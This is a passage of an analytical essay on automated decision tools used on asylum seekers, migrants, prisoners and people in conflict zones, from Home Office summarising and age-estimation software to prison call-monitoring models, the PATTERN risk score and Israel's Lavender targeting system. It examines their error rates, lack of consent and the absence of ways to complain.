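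The definition of a failed summary also changed between the pilot and the rollout. In the pilot, specialists rejected a summary if it was inaccurate or missing information. Under the later definition, which Illingworth quotes from a freedom of information response, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency. The marking form also has a score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not cause a failure.

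The later test is stricter than the earlier one because it fails accurate but useless summaries, but more lenient because it can pass a summary that omits a crucial fact if the specialist still finds it useful. The rise from 9 to 22 per cent therefore does not establish Open Rights Group's claim that error rates are higher than in the pilot, though they may well be.

Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed the first check, 45 (22 per cent) failed and 19 had neither result. Summaries that failed or that a checker flagged were supposed to go to a second review, but specialists reviewed only 56 of them and failed 30. Those 30 are about 15 per cent of all the summaries, which is a better minimum for the failure rate than 22 per cent if the second reviewer was correcting mistakes by the first.

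Even 15 per cent would mean thousands of poor summaries, perhaps 10,000 if the estimate of 70,000 is right. Caseworkers can report a bad summary by writing to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth attributes that low number more to the inbox than to the quality of the summaries.

The search tool has no equivalent check. Turley confirmed in August that the Home Office had stopped testing it. That is hard to reconcile with the recommendation to keep monitoring, especially as the tool has been in use for longer.

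### The Home Office's defence

Ministers have consistently responded that the tools don't decide anything. Norris told Parliament on 28 April, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), that a decision-maker cannot use the summarising tool to decide a claim. Caseworkers must still read all the evidence, and in a letter in June he pointed to a monthly quality check on whether they do. In October a spokesperson said that the department regularly monitors the tools and has promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

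A bad summary is mostly a nuisance if caseworkers still read the whole transcript, but the 23 minutes the tool saves come out of the time they spend reviewing it. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes a bit too far, since people read a long document faster when they already know roughly what is in it. Still, it would be surprising if review time fell by a third without anybody skimming. In the pilot, the Home Office looked into over-reliance by interviewing 11 caseworkers. None thought the summary had influenced them, but people are poor judges of what influences them. A better test would give caseworkers summaries of old cases with known omissions and count how many omissions they notice.

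The human process also has flaws. The borders inspectorate found that the quality of asylum decisions fell to an "unacceptable level" between June and December 2025 and linked the fall to pressure to clear the backlog, Electronic Immigration Network reports. The summarising tool cannot have caused this because it had not yet reached most caseworkers. The search tool had, but the published findings don't isolate its effect. A reliable tool might help overworked officials, but they also have the least time to check its output, which makes an unreliable tool most dangerous in their hands.

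There is also little sign yet that the tools have made the system faster. Open Rights Group calculated that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent. Many things besides software affect those numbers, so they don't prove that the tools failed, but they make it harder to justify the rollout by the minutes saved in a pilot.

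None of the Home Office's arguments explains why claimants should not be told. A notice and a copy of the summary would cost very little, and claimants know best what they said. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group and published in March 2026 concluded that the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully by failing to follow the government's own AI Playbook, a guide to using AI safely, and to bring the tools into line with domestic regulations and international obligations. It also warned that the department may be breaching data protection law by giving people no chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. According to Electronic Immigration Network, the lawyers think their findings could help applicants challenge decisions in which the tools played a part. However, claimants who have never heard of the tools are unlikely to bring a challenge.

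The courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have all listed their summarising tools on the government's public register of algorithms, but the Home Office has listed neither asylum tool. It says it is completing its records retrospectively because development began before registration became mandatory.

### Estimating age from a face

The Home Office plans to start using facial age estimation at the border in 2027. Some people who arrive without documents claim to be under 18, and officials have to decide whether to treat them as children. A child they class as an adult goes into adult accommodation, may face detention, and loses safeguards such as a responsible adult at the asylum interview.

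The existing rule favours the claimant. Two officers must independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" an age significantly over 18 before treating them as an adult. If the officers have doubts but the threshold is not met, they treat the person as a child and refer them to a local authority for a fuller assessment. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, notes that the officers usually decide before the young person has seen a lawyer, and that their decision cannot be appealed, only challenged by judicial review. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld the policy on the ground that people could challenge wrong decisions individually, which is a lot to expect of a 16-year-old who has just arrived by small boat.

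The case for trying something new is that officers often misjudge age. Three charities counted more than 1,300 children whom officials had wrongly assessed as adults between January 2022 and June 2023. The borders inspectorate later examined 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities had since decided the cases of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. The error rate across all adult decisions may be lower, because the cases that reach a local authority are likely to be the more doubtful ones. It is still a very bad result, and the number of people affected is growing. Electronic Immigration Network reports that 6,420 people had their age assessed in the year to March 2026, or 7 per cent of asylum claimants, compared with between 1 and 3 per cent a year before 2020.

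Developers train an age estimation model on a very large set of photographs of people whose ages they know. The model converts each face into a set of numbers and learns which patterns go with which ages. It can then estimate a person's age from a new photograph, without trying to identify them. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) argues that the estimate gives officers a repeatable check on their judgement, with known error rates, and costs much less than X-rays or scans. The software is cheap. Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* puts the three-year contract at £322,000, or about £17 for each person assessed at current numbers.

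According to the Home Office's guide, even the best age-estimation systems have an error margin of about 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18. An overestimate of that size would classify a 16-year-old as an adult.

The Home Office's own tests were more worrying than the guide. Lighthouse Reports obtained an internal report on them from April 2025. Officials had tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. Only about 500 people in the test had photographs from their first encounter with officials, which is when the Home Office plans to use the tool. Those photographs were routinely worse than later pictures of the same people.

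The best-performing algorithm tended to overestimate the age of minors, and its average estimate for 17-year-olds was over 18. It did worse on female faces. Its average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls from the region it was 4.6 years, enough to put a 14-year-old's estimated age over 18. People from sub-Saharan Africa were also the largest group whose ages officials questioned in 2025. The report does not name the algorithm's supplier, so it is unclear whether it was Cognitec, the German company whose software the Home Office has since chosen.

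Lighthouse Reports used results for Cognitec's software published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The software classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as 18 or over in webcam photographs taken by border officers, and more than a third in better photographs from an immigration office. Across all the sets of photographs, it classed more than half of 16-year-olds from West Africa as adults, compared with fewer than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe.

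These failure rates are based on a cutoff at an estimated age of 18, which the Home Office has not said it will use. It could set a higher "challenge age", such as 24, and disregard any estimate below that, much as shops ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25. Fewer children would then be counted as adults, but more adults would be counted as children. POST, Parliament's science office, notes that counting adults as children can also put children at risk, because adults may be placed among them.

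A higher challenge age also widens the relative gap between groups. With a challenge age of 18, a West African 16-year-old is more than twice as likely as an Eastern European to be misclassified, and at 24 more than ten times as likely. The higher age still doesn't make things worse for West Africans. Suppose, using invented figures, that the error rate fell from 55 to 11 per cent for West Africans and from 25 to 1 per cent for Eastern Europeans. West African children would be much safer than before, although they would account for nearly all of the remaining mistakes.

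Nobody has published a comparison between officers working alone and officers working with the software, which is the only way to settle whether the tool would help. The comparison is complicated because the two judgements are not independent. An officer doubts a boy's age because his face looks old, and the software then examines the same face. If months of hardship have aged him, both are likely to make the same mistake, and the officer will feel more certain of the wrong age. The internal report suggests that stress and trauma affected the estimates, but their effect could not be separated from that of the poor photographs.

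Human Rights Watch argues in *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) that the government should scrap the plan. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium accepts that the software might assist an initial decision but warns of significant risks, as Electronic Immigration Network reports. The consortium's position is stronger, provided that the Home Office tests the software on photographs taken at the border and uses it only as evidence that someone is a child. An estimate of 17 would then be a reason to overrule two officers who had judged someone to be an adult, but an estimate of 23 would have no effect on the decision. This rule would result in more adults being treated as children, but it would use the tool to correct the error that the inspectorate found.

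The government deserves some credit for testing before use. A ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament in July 2025 aimed for full integration during 2026, but the department has since allowed another year and commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the trials. It has been much less willing to show outsiders the results. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* reports that the department refused a request for the internal report, saying officials needed a "safe space" for debate, and that it disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age assessment days before announcing the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, suspects that ministers wanted to avoid its verdict, which he thinks would have been "quite damning". In *Email Shabana Mahmood*, the legal campaign group Foxglove was still asking for the impact assessments in October 2026.

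### Visa applicants and travellers

The Home Office had faced a similar dispute before. From 2015 it used a streaming tool to rate visa applications green, amber or red for risk, with nationality as one of the factors. Officials gave red applications more scrutiny and refused more of them. Applicants saw the decision on their application but not its colour rating.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with Foxglove's help. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and reinforced its own results, because refusals made a nationality look riskier, which sent more of its applicants to the red stream and led to more refusals. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a hearing, and promised a redesign without accepting the allegations. No court therefore examined how the tool worked or how many people it had harmed.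 The challengers could bring the case partly because the borders inspectorate had described the tool in published reports. Individual applicants, most of them abroad and many without a right of appeal, had little chance of discovering it.

The immigration system still uses sorting tools. In *Automated Discrimination*, Chiusi (2026) lists several in use or on trial, including one called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which he describes as opaque.

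The European Union's iBorderCtrl project is more famous than the visa tool, though it affected far fewer people. It ran from 2016 to 2019 on about €4.5 million of EU research money. Before their journey, travellers from outside the EU would answer questions from an animated border guard. Software would analyse their small facial movements for signs of lying, and the results would contribute to a risk score. In an early test on 32 people, some of whom were told to lie, the software was right about three-quarters of the time.

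That accuracy would be useless at a border. If 10 of every 10,000 travellers were lying and the software judged about 75 per cent of both liars and honest people correctly, it would catch seven or eight liars and accuse about 2,500 honest travellers. People acting out a lie in a laboratory may also behave differently from frightened people telling the truth. When a reporter for The Intercept tried the system in 2019 and answered honestly, it judged four of her 16 answers to be false.

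The iBorderCtrl lie detector is weak evidence for Molnar's description of such systems as experiments on migrants. Its border trials used volunteers, the scores did not decide who could enter, and the intended users included tourists and business travellers as well as people with few rights. The EU did not go on to deploy it. The better complaint is that the public paid for research into a very doubtful idea and could not read all of the results. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, had to sue for the project's documents and got only some of them, because the EU courts protected parts of the file as commercially sensitive.

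US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a machine-learning model called the Hurricane Score on people it was supervising in the community during their immigration cases. The score estimated how likely a person was to abscond, and officers could consider it when deciding how closely to monitor them, for instance with an ankle tag. ICE began using the model in February 2019 and had retired it by July 2026.

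Very little is publicly known about how accurate the score was, and ICE could not easily have worked it out from its own records. If someone with a high score wears an ankle tag and turns up to every appointment, the score may have been wrong or the tag may have worked. To find out which, ICE would have had to supervise some people without regard to their scores and compare the results. The person wearing the tag had even less to go on. An officer made the decision and could give other reasons for it, so even someone who knew about the score could not tell whether it had affected the decision.

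### A tool meant to help refugees

GeoMatch, developed by researchers at the Immigration Policy Lab of Stanford University and ETH Zurich, recommends where in a country to settle refugees. It learns from records of earlier arrivals which kinds of people found work in which places. It predicts each new family's chance of employment in every location, then looks for the placements with the highest predicted employment overall that stay within each location's capacity.

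In a 2018 paper in *Science*, Kirk Bansak and colleagues tested an algorithm for placing refugees on past data from the United States and Switzerland. They estimated that it would have raised refugees' employment by roughly 40 per cent in the United States and 70 per cent in Switzerland compared with the placements officials made. These estimates are for placements that never happened, so they could be too optimistic. The Swiss authorities agreed to a trial that places some people with the algorithm and others in the usual way, which is the right way to test the estimates.

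The main objection is that the refugees did not choose the tool's goal. A family may care more about living near relatives, a school or a hospital than about finding a job quickly. Maximising total employment can also disadvantage people whose prospects are poor everywhere. If the records suggest that a woman with small children is unlikely to find work in any town, placing her in the best one adds little to expected employment, so the algorithm will tend to give that place to someone else. The records may reflect discrimination by employers as much as anything about her.

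These are good reasons to ask refugees what they want and include their answers, which the method allows, but weaker reasons to reject the method, because the usual alternative in Switzerland is close to a lottery and also ignores their wishes. Refugees placed by GeoMatch have no more recourse than other migrants, and someone sent to the wrong town would never know that another would have been better. But here a bad placement also costs the government money, in benefits paid to people who could have been working, so the government has its own reason to find out whether the tool works.

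## Prisoners and the absence of a way to refuse

When people in American prisons phone home, a recorded message at the start of the call tells them that someone may be listening. In that respect they are better off than the asylum seekers whose interviews the Home Office summarises without telling them. But while a bank customer who hears a similar message can hang up, write a letter or change banks, a prisoner has to use the phone company the prison has chosen or not phone at all.

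### A model trained on prisoners' calls

Securus Technologies, one of the two biggest American prison phone companies, began building AI tools in 2023 from its archive of recorded calls. Its president, Kevin Elder, told MIT Technology Review in late 2025 that the company had trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and was working on others for particular states and counties. By then the tool had been in early use for about a year, according to Scripps News. Securus would not say where it was being used. Its customers include jails, where many people are awaiting trial.

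Prison investigators can use the tool on a suspect's conversations or on a random selection. It analyses phone and video calls, texts and emails, and flags passages that may be about a crime. A human reviewer reads each flagged passage and can send it to the investigators. Securus has not explained how it trained the model to recognise criminal calls. If the training examples came from past investigations, they will partly reflect whom investigators already suspected.

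Transcription is another likely source of mistakes. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from five large technology companies and found that it got about 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Today's systems are much better, but prison calls are noisy and full of slang. A joke about killing somebody can also look like a threat in a transcript.

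Securus Technologies says it wants to catch crimes while people are still planning them. That is a reasonable aim, since some prisoners use the phone to arrange drug deliveries or threaten witnesses, and staff cannot listen to every call. Elder said the company's monitoring had helped to disrupt human trafficking and gang activity, and to identify staff who smuggled in contraband. But Securus gave the magazine no example of a crime that the new model had uncovered. In a press release for a trade conference in February 2026, the company was already promoting its products as a move from "reactive monitoring to proactive prevention".

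The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* (2025) traces simpler AI monitoring back to 2017, when a company now called LEO Technologies began marketing Verus, which transcribes calls and searches them for keywords. At least three states later used Verus to look for mentions of coronavirus. Prisons once bought such tools as extras, but the big phone companies now often include them as standard. Jails are still adopting them, and WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026) reports that the New Orleans jail announced plans for AI call monitoring in August 2026.

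### Consent and cost

American courts have generally held that prisoners consent to being recorded if they keep talking after a warning that the call is recorded. Futurism reports that Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' advocacy group Worth Rises, calls this "coercive consent" because prisoners have no other way to talk to their families. Visits may require a day's travel, and the company that runs the phones often carries the electronic messages too. The person who answers at home has no better choice and usually hasn't been accused of anything.

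Even if prisoners' consent to recording is adequate, it is a stretch to treat it as consent to training a commercial product. MIT Technology Review asked Securus whether prisoners could keep their calls out of the training data. The company did not answer directly but said that prisons and jails set their own recording policies.

In most states, prisoners and their families also pay for the calls, and therefore for much of the surveillance. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits what phone companies can charge them. The FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communications Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025) lists $569.9 million in reported industry spending on safety and security. Recording, monitoring and voice biometrics accounted for about $289 million of that, or half.

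In 2024 the FCC largely left those three items out of its calculations and capped prison calls at 6 cents a minute. In October 2025 it decided to count every security cost the companies had reported, and raised the cap to 11 cents. At that rate a 15-minute call every day costs $49.50 a month instead of $27. Surveillance accounts for only part of the increase, which also includes 2 cents for the prisons' own costs and an allowance for inflation. The FCC said its data were too poor to separate the costs of running a phone service from the costs of police work, so it let the companies charge callers for both.

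The companies and sheriffs had argued that the 2024 caps made some jails unprofitable to serve. Bertram (2025), in *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps*, objects that nobody published data to support this, and that the FCC could name only one sheriff who had ended phone service. That sheriff was in Baxter County, Arkansas, where the jail cancelled all detainees' calls in March 2025, according to Prison Phone Justice. One jail is poor evidence that the industry is in trouble, but it clearly shows how dependent detainees are, since they lost their calls when their jail was in a dispute over prices.

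A federal appeals court upheld most of the 2024 rules in October 2026. UCC Media Justice, a campaign group that took part in the case, says the court left security costs to a separate challenge to the 2025 rates, which the court expects to hear next year.

### Voice-prints

A voice-print is a set of numbers that software calculates from a recording of someone's speech and compares with later recordings. In 2019 John Dukes, a former prisoner at Sing Sing in New York, told The Intercept that a counsellor had given him phrases to read into a phone so that the prison could obtain his voice-print, and that he would have lost his phone access if he had refused. He called the voice-print "another part of myself that I had to give away". New York's prison department said at the time that about 92 per cent of its prisoners had enrolled.

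Banks were already identifying customers by voice, so prisoners were not the first to encounter the technology. Britain's tax authority had also begun collecting voice-prints from callers to its helpline without properly asking them. A privacy group complained, and in 2019 the data protection regulator made the authority delete about five million. The comparison is loose because the two countries have very different privacy laws, but the taxpayers had a regulator that could order deletion.

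Voice-prints can protect prisoners. Each prisoner has a personal number for making calls, which others sometimes steal or force them to hand over. Checking the caller's voice against the one print belonging to that number would catch many thefts. Newer products do far more than check for stolen numbers. Stan (2026), in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, compares two descriptions of LEO Technologies' Verus Voice AI. The press release emphasises stolen numbers and human review, while the product's web page invites agencies to "upload any voice sample" and search all conversations for a match.

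A wide search also produces more mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different voices once in every thousand comparisons. Checking one caller against one print then carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of error. Searching for an unknown voice among 30,000 prints would produce about 30 false matches, and an investigator would have to work out which match, if any, was right. (The error rate is invented.)

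Immigration detainees may be the next group to have their voices profiled. ICE has asked companies about using calls already in its archives to build voice profiles of detainees and the people they phoned. None of them could refuse to give a voice sample, because the agency already has the recordings. Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees (SCOOP)*, reports that when a company asked how long ICE would keep the profiles, the agency replied that it had not specified a period.

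### PATTERN

PATTERN is a risk score that affects when people leave federal prison. Under the First Step Act of 2018, many federal prisoners earn time credits by taking part in classes, work and treatment. They can use the credits to move earlier to a halfway house or home confinement, or to begin supervised release up to a year early. Usually, only prisoners rated by PATTERN as a minimum or low risk of reoffending can use them, although a warden can make exceptions. Two people who took the same classes can go home at different times because of their scores.

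Prisoners gain points for factors such as youth, past convictions and breaking prison rules, and lose points for completing programmes. Researchers set these points by studying which released prisoners had been rearrested or returned to custody within three years. Men and women have separate scales, because women are rearrested less often and a common scale would overstate their risk.

The Act requires a review of the tool every year. In a critical review published in 2021, the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, found that PATTERN ranked people fairly well. It gave a person who later reoffended a higher score than one who did not between 70% and 80% of the time. But compared with its predictions for white prisoners, it overestimated the general risk of reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners, including Black women. It also underestimated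 the risk of violent reoffending for some minority groups. The Justice Department disclosed that about 14,000 people had been in the wrong risk category, and it later adopted a revised version of the tool.

The overestimate may be larger than the reviewers could measure, because they used rearrests to measure reoffending. If the police arrest Black men more readily than white men for the same conduct, some of the difference in rearrests comes from policing.

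Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, found that two parts of the Justice Department classified PATTERN differently in the federal government's 2025 public inventory of its AI systems. The Office of Justice Programs labeled it high-impact, meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Federal Bureau of Prisons did not, though both entries had carried the equivalent label a year earlier. Agencies have to answer the inventory's questions about testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals only for systems with the label.

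The Bureau's choice is hard to defend, because the law ties the use of time credits to the risk level, and an extra year in prison is a significant effect by any standard. The split between the agencies is also backwards. The Office of Justice Programs, which includes the institute that reviews PATTERN, accepted the label, while the Bureau, which holds the prisoners and applies the score to them, did not have to answer the question about appeals. Even the label guarantees little. According to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, Justice Department agencies had not yet completed the required assessments of their high-impact systems, ahead of an April 2026 deadline.

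### Predicting violence

In July 2025 the Ministry of Justice in London announced an "AI violence predictor" for prisons in England and Wales. The prison service already had a simpler statistical score for predicting violence, the Violence in Prisons Estimator. The Marshall Project reports that the new tool will analyse data including a prisoner's age and previous involvement in violent incidents, so that staff can act before someone gets hurt. If officers record everyone in a fight as involved, a man who has been attacked twice may look more dangerous than the men who attacked him.

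Michigan planned to begin testing something similar in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The state holds about 32,000 people at four security levels, which affect how freely they can move and which courses they can take. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that officials expect the new system to predict violence about 30 per cent more accurately, but that their announcement did not explain the calculation. Suppose that 10 of every 100 prisoners whom the old system rated dangerous went on to assault someone. If a 30 per cent improvement raised that to 13, the other 87 would still live under tighter restrictions for violence they were not going to commit. (These numbers are invented too.)

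Prisoners have more to gain from a good violence predictor than anyone except the staff. Assaults between American prisoners rose by 54 per cent from 2019 to 2024, according to figures the state cites. Prisoners cannot refuse a risk score, but they also cannot move away from a violent cellmate, so rejecting all prediction in prisons would leave those with violent cellmates in danger.

### Records, courts and inspectors

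Prisons ought to be good places to find a system's mistakes because they know where everyone is, document most serious assaults and keep recordings of phone calls. By contrast, Robodebt letters went to old addresses, and nobody knows what happened to most applicants whom the Home Office's visa tool marked red. Michigan could calculate its new scores for six months without showing them to staff, then check them against the assaults that followed. If staff act on the scores from the first day, the results will be as hard to interpret as those of ICE's Hurricane Score.

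PATTERN is the best evidence that this potential is real. Researchers found its racial errors by comparing scores with later arrests, without any prisoner having to complain first. Few of the welfare or immigration systems have had checks as regular or as public. But Congress had to pass a law to require the reviews, and thousands of people were in the wrong category before the errors became known.

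No comparable law covers the phone models, and their record is much worse. Courts have caught one kind of failure, the recording of confidential calls between prisoners and their lawyers. Securus has faced lawsuits over this in several states and settled some, while denying that it recorded protected calls on purpose. In The Legal Aid Society's *LAS Suit*, New York lawyers object to surveillance of prisoners' calls to a legal helpline. Lawyers discovered these problems because the calls were their own, and they knew how to sue over them.

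A prisoner whom the software wrongly flags may lose privileges or be moved without learning that a model was involved. If he finds out and wants to sue in federal court, the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 requires him to exhaust the prison's own complaints process first. The Act also limits the fees his lawyer can recover if he wins, so few lawyers will take a case over a month's lost phone calls.

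Inspectors have done a little better. New York City officials say Securus overhauled its safeguards after a review by the city's Department of Investigation (Hoodline, 2026). Public defenders and privacy groups objected that AI monitoring extends surveillance to prisoners' friends and families, according to StateScoop, but in May 2026 the city still planned to renew the company's contract. Jail officials argued that changing supplier would disrupt people's calls. In England and Wales, the prisons inspectorate surveys a sample of prisoners at each jail it inspects. These surveys could reveal problems without anyone filing a complaint, but prisoners can report only the effects they notice.

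Checking the Securus model would not be difficult. Independent listeners could review a random sample of flagged calls, mixed with unflagged ones so that they did not know which were which, and count the mistaken flags. A much larger sample of unflagged calls would give some idea of what the model misses. Securus has the recordings, and any prison in the pilot could make the test a condition of its contract.

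## Conflict zones and the lack of a forum for complaints

A prisoner who sues over a wrongly flagged phone call has to go through the prison's complaints process and find a willing lawyer, but can then take the case to court. A family in Gaza whose home the Israeli air force bombs by mistake has almost nowhere to bring a complaint. A 2012 Israeli law exempts the state from paying damages to residents of a place that the government has declared enemy territory. The government gave Gaza that status in 2014, and Israel's Supreme Court upheld the exemption in 2022 in the case of a 15-year-old boy whom soldiers had shot.

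The International Criminal Court can prosecute commanders, and the International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, but neither takes up a family's complaint that an army targeted the wrong house. Israel's army says it investigates exceptional incidents, which leaves the family relying on the same army that bombed the house. Laws and public registers on AI mostly exclude military systems, so they don't help the family either.

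### What Israel's targeting systems produce

Israel has used at least two AI systems to propose targets in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender scores people. The evidence about the Gospel is stronger because the army has publicly described that system.

On 2 November 2023, four weeks into the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October, the Israeli army's spokesperson said the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes the statement and an interview that Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, gave earlier that year. Kochavi said the army had at times found only 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system it switched on in 2021 produced 100 a day. By the army's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the new war, or about 430 a day, compared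 with about 136 a day during the 11-day war of 2021. Software doesn't explain the whole increase. The magazine's seven anonymous intelligence sources said the army had also become willing to bomb the homes of junior Hamas members, which it had rarely done before.

Most of what is known about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call. It relies on six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. According to them, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at the peak. A tracking tool called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a target entered his family's home, and the air force then bombed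 the house, usually at night. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The army rejected much of this. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack. It said that analysts had to verify each target independently and that commanders had to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. The army also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

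That last denial is hard to believe. In a lecture in February 2023, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that rates people by their resemblance to known militants. He said the unit first used it in Gaza in 2021 and found Hamas missile squad commanders with it. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that the system was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

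Like the army, the lecturer also insisted that people make the final decisions. Only the anonymous officers contradict this. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the army opens its systems to them. Still, the officers are fairly credible, because they described their own part in the killing and some defended the system.

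### A known error rate

Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers have a list of known militants (the positives) and a much larger population whose status is uncertain, but no list of confirmed civilians. The model can therefore learn only how much a person resembles the people on the list.

In 2008 the computer scientists Charles Elkan and Keith Noto worked out how to turn that resemblance into a probability. The chance that a person with certain characteristics is a militant equals the share of people with those characteristics who are on the list, divided by the share of all militants who are on it. If the list covers one militant in ten, and 5 per cent of people with a certain pattern of calls and contacts are on it, then 0.05 / 0.1 = 50 per cent of the people with that pattern are militants.

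The formula works only if the known militants are a random sample of all militants. One of the officers told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so its list probably overrepresented senior ones. The army then used the model to find juniors, who may live and use their phones quite differently. It is not publicly known whether Unit 8200 used this formula or corrected for the problem some other way.

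According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. A random audit like this can find mistakes even if nobody complains. If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 contained 3,700 people who were not militants. Even so, the army then let officers adopt the system's lists without looking at the intelligence behind them.

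The true error rate could easily be higher. The checkers compared the names with Israel's own intelligence, which may have been wrong. A source who worked with the data science team said the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained the model partly on civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted civil defence workers as correct identifications.

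Officers also lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and an accuracy rate measured at one threshold does not hold at a lower one. In a hypothetical split, if the first 20,000 names were 90 per cent accurate and the next 17,000 only 60 per cent, 8,800 of the 37,000 would be wrong, or nearly a quarter. Israel estimated at the time that Hamas had about 30,000 members, so a list of 37,000 must have included at least 7,000 people from outside Hamas, though some of them would have belonged to Islamic Jihad.

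The often-quoted review time of 20 seconds comes from one senior officer, who said he spent it checking that the target was a man, usually by voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant the system had made a mistake. The check would not catch the mistake if a militant had given his old phone to his son or brother, and the same officer said phones passed on like this caused most of Lavender's errors.

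A more accurate model would have saved fewer lives than the argument about error rates suggests. Suppose the air force bombs 1,000 homes, each containing the target and five civilians, and in 100 of them the target is a misidentified civilian. If everyone dies, the strikes kill 5,100 civilians, including 600 in the mistaken attacks. Perfect identification would save those 600, but the other 4,500 would still die. (These figures are also invented, and are lower than the limits the officers described.) Most of the deaths in this example result from commanders' decision to bomb junior militants at home with their families.

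The army also used software to estimate where civilians were. A map divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each one by the share of its residents who had left, estimated largely from the location of their phones. Human Rights Watch points out that phone masts locate people only roughly, and that Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza. A block could look empty because the families still there could not charge their phones.

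### Eyes, faces and fingerprints

During the war Israel also introduced facial recognition in Gaza. IAPP's *Israel establishes facial recognition program*, which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that the army first used it to look for Israeli hostages, then to find people with ties to Hamas and to catalogue Palestinians' faces. The system sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. The newspaper reported that soldiers detained the poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint in November 2023 and released him two days later. He had written for *The New Yorker*, and editors and writers abroad publicised his arrest, a kind of help very few people in Gaza could have called on.

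Aid agencies had been collecting biometric data for two decades by then. In 2002 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, began scanning the irises of Afghans who were going home from Pakistan, so that nobody could collect the travel grant twice. It had tested more than 200,000 people by October 2003. Katja Lindskov Jacobsen, a Danish researcher who has studied the programme as an experiment on refugees, argues that the agency trusted the scanner too much. If the scanner wrongly matched a refugee to someone else's scan, the agency would refuse the grant. The refugee could protest that this was a first visit, but someone trying to claim twice would say the same. Nobody knows how often this happened, because the agency had no other way to tell a false match from a repeat claim.

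The better-documented failures come from later uses of the data. In Kenya, many poor citizens living near the refugee camps had registered as refugees during droughts to get food. When they later applied for national identity cards, officials turned them away because their fingerprints were in the refugee database. Rights groups put the number at about 40,000. In Bangladesh, UNHCR and the government registered more than 800,000 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, and Bangladesh passed their details to the government they had fled. In a 2021 investigation, Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 of the refugees, nearly all of whom said that nobody had told them the data would be used for anything other than arranging aid. UNHCR replied that it had asked for their consent.

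American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from people at checkpoints, in prisons and in whole villages. By 2011 they had records on about 2.2 million Iraqis and 1.1 million Afghans, including roughly one in four Iraqi men of fighting age, according to *The New York Times*. The records helped them catch people whose fingerprints had been found on bombs. But the data remained after the occupation ended. The Taliban captured some of the scanners in August 2021, although there is little firm evidence of how much data they could extract. The following year German security researchers bought a similar device on eBay that held records of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq.

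An Iraqi in a military prison had no practical way to sue over a mistaken match, as one man in the United States did. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and held him for two weeks. Spanish police identified the right man. Mayfield sued, and the government apologised and paid him $2 million.

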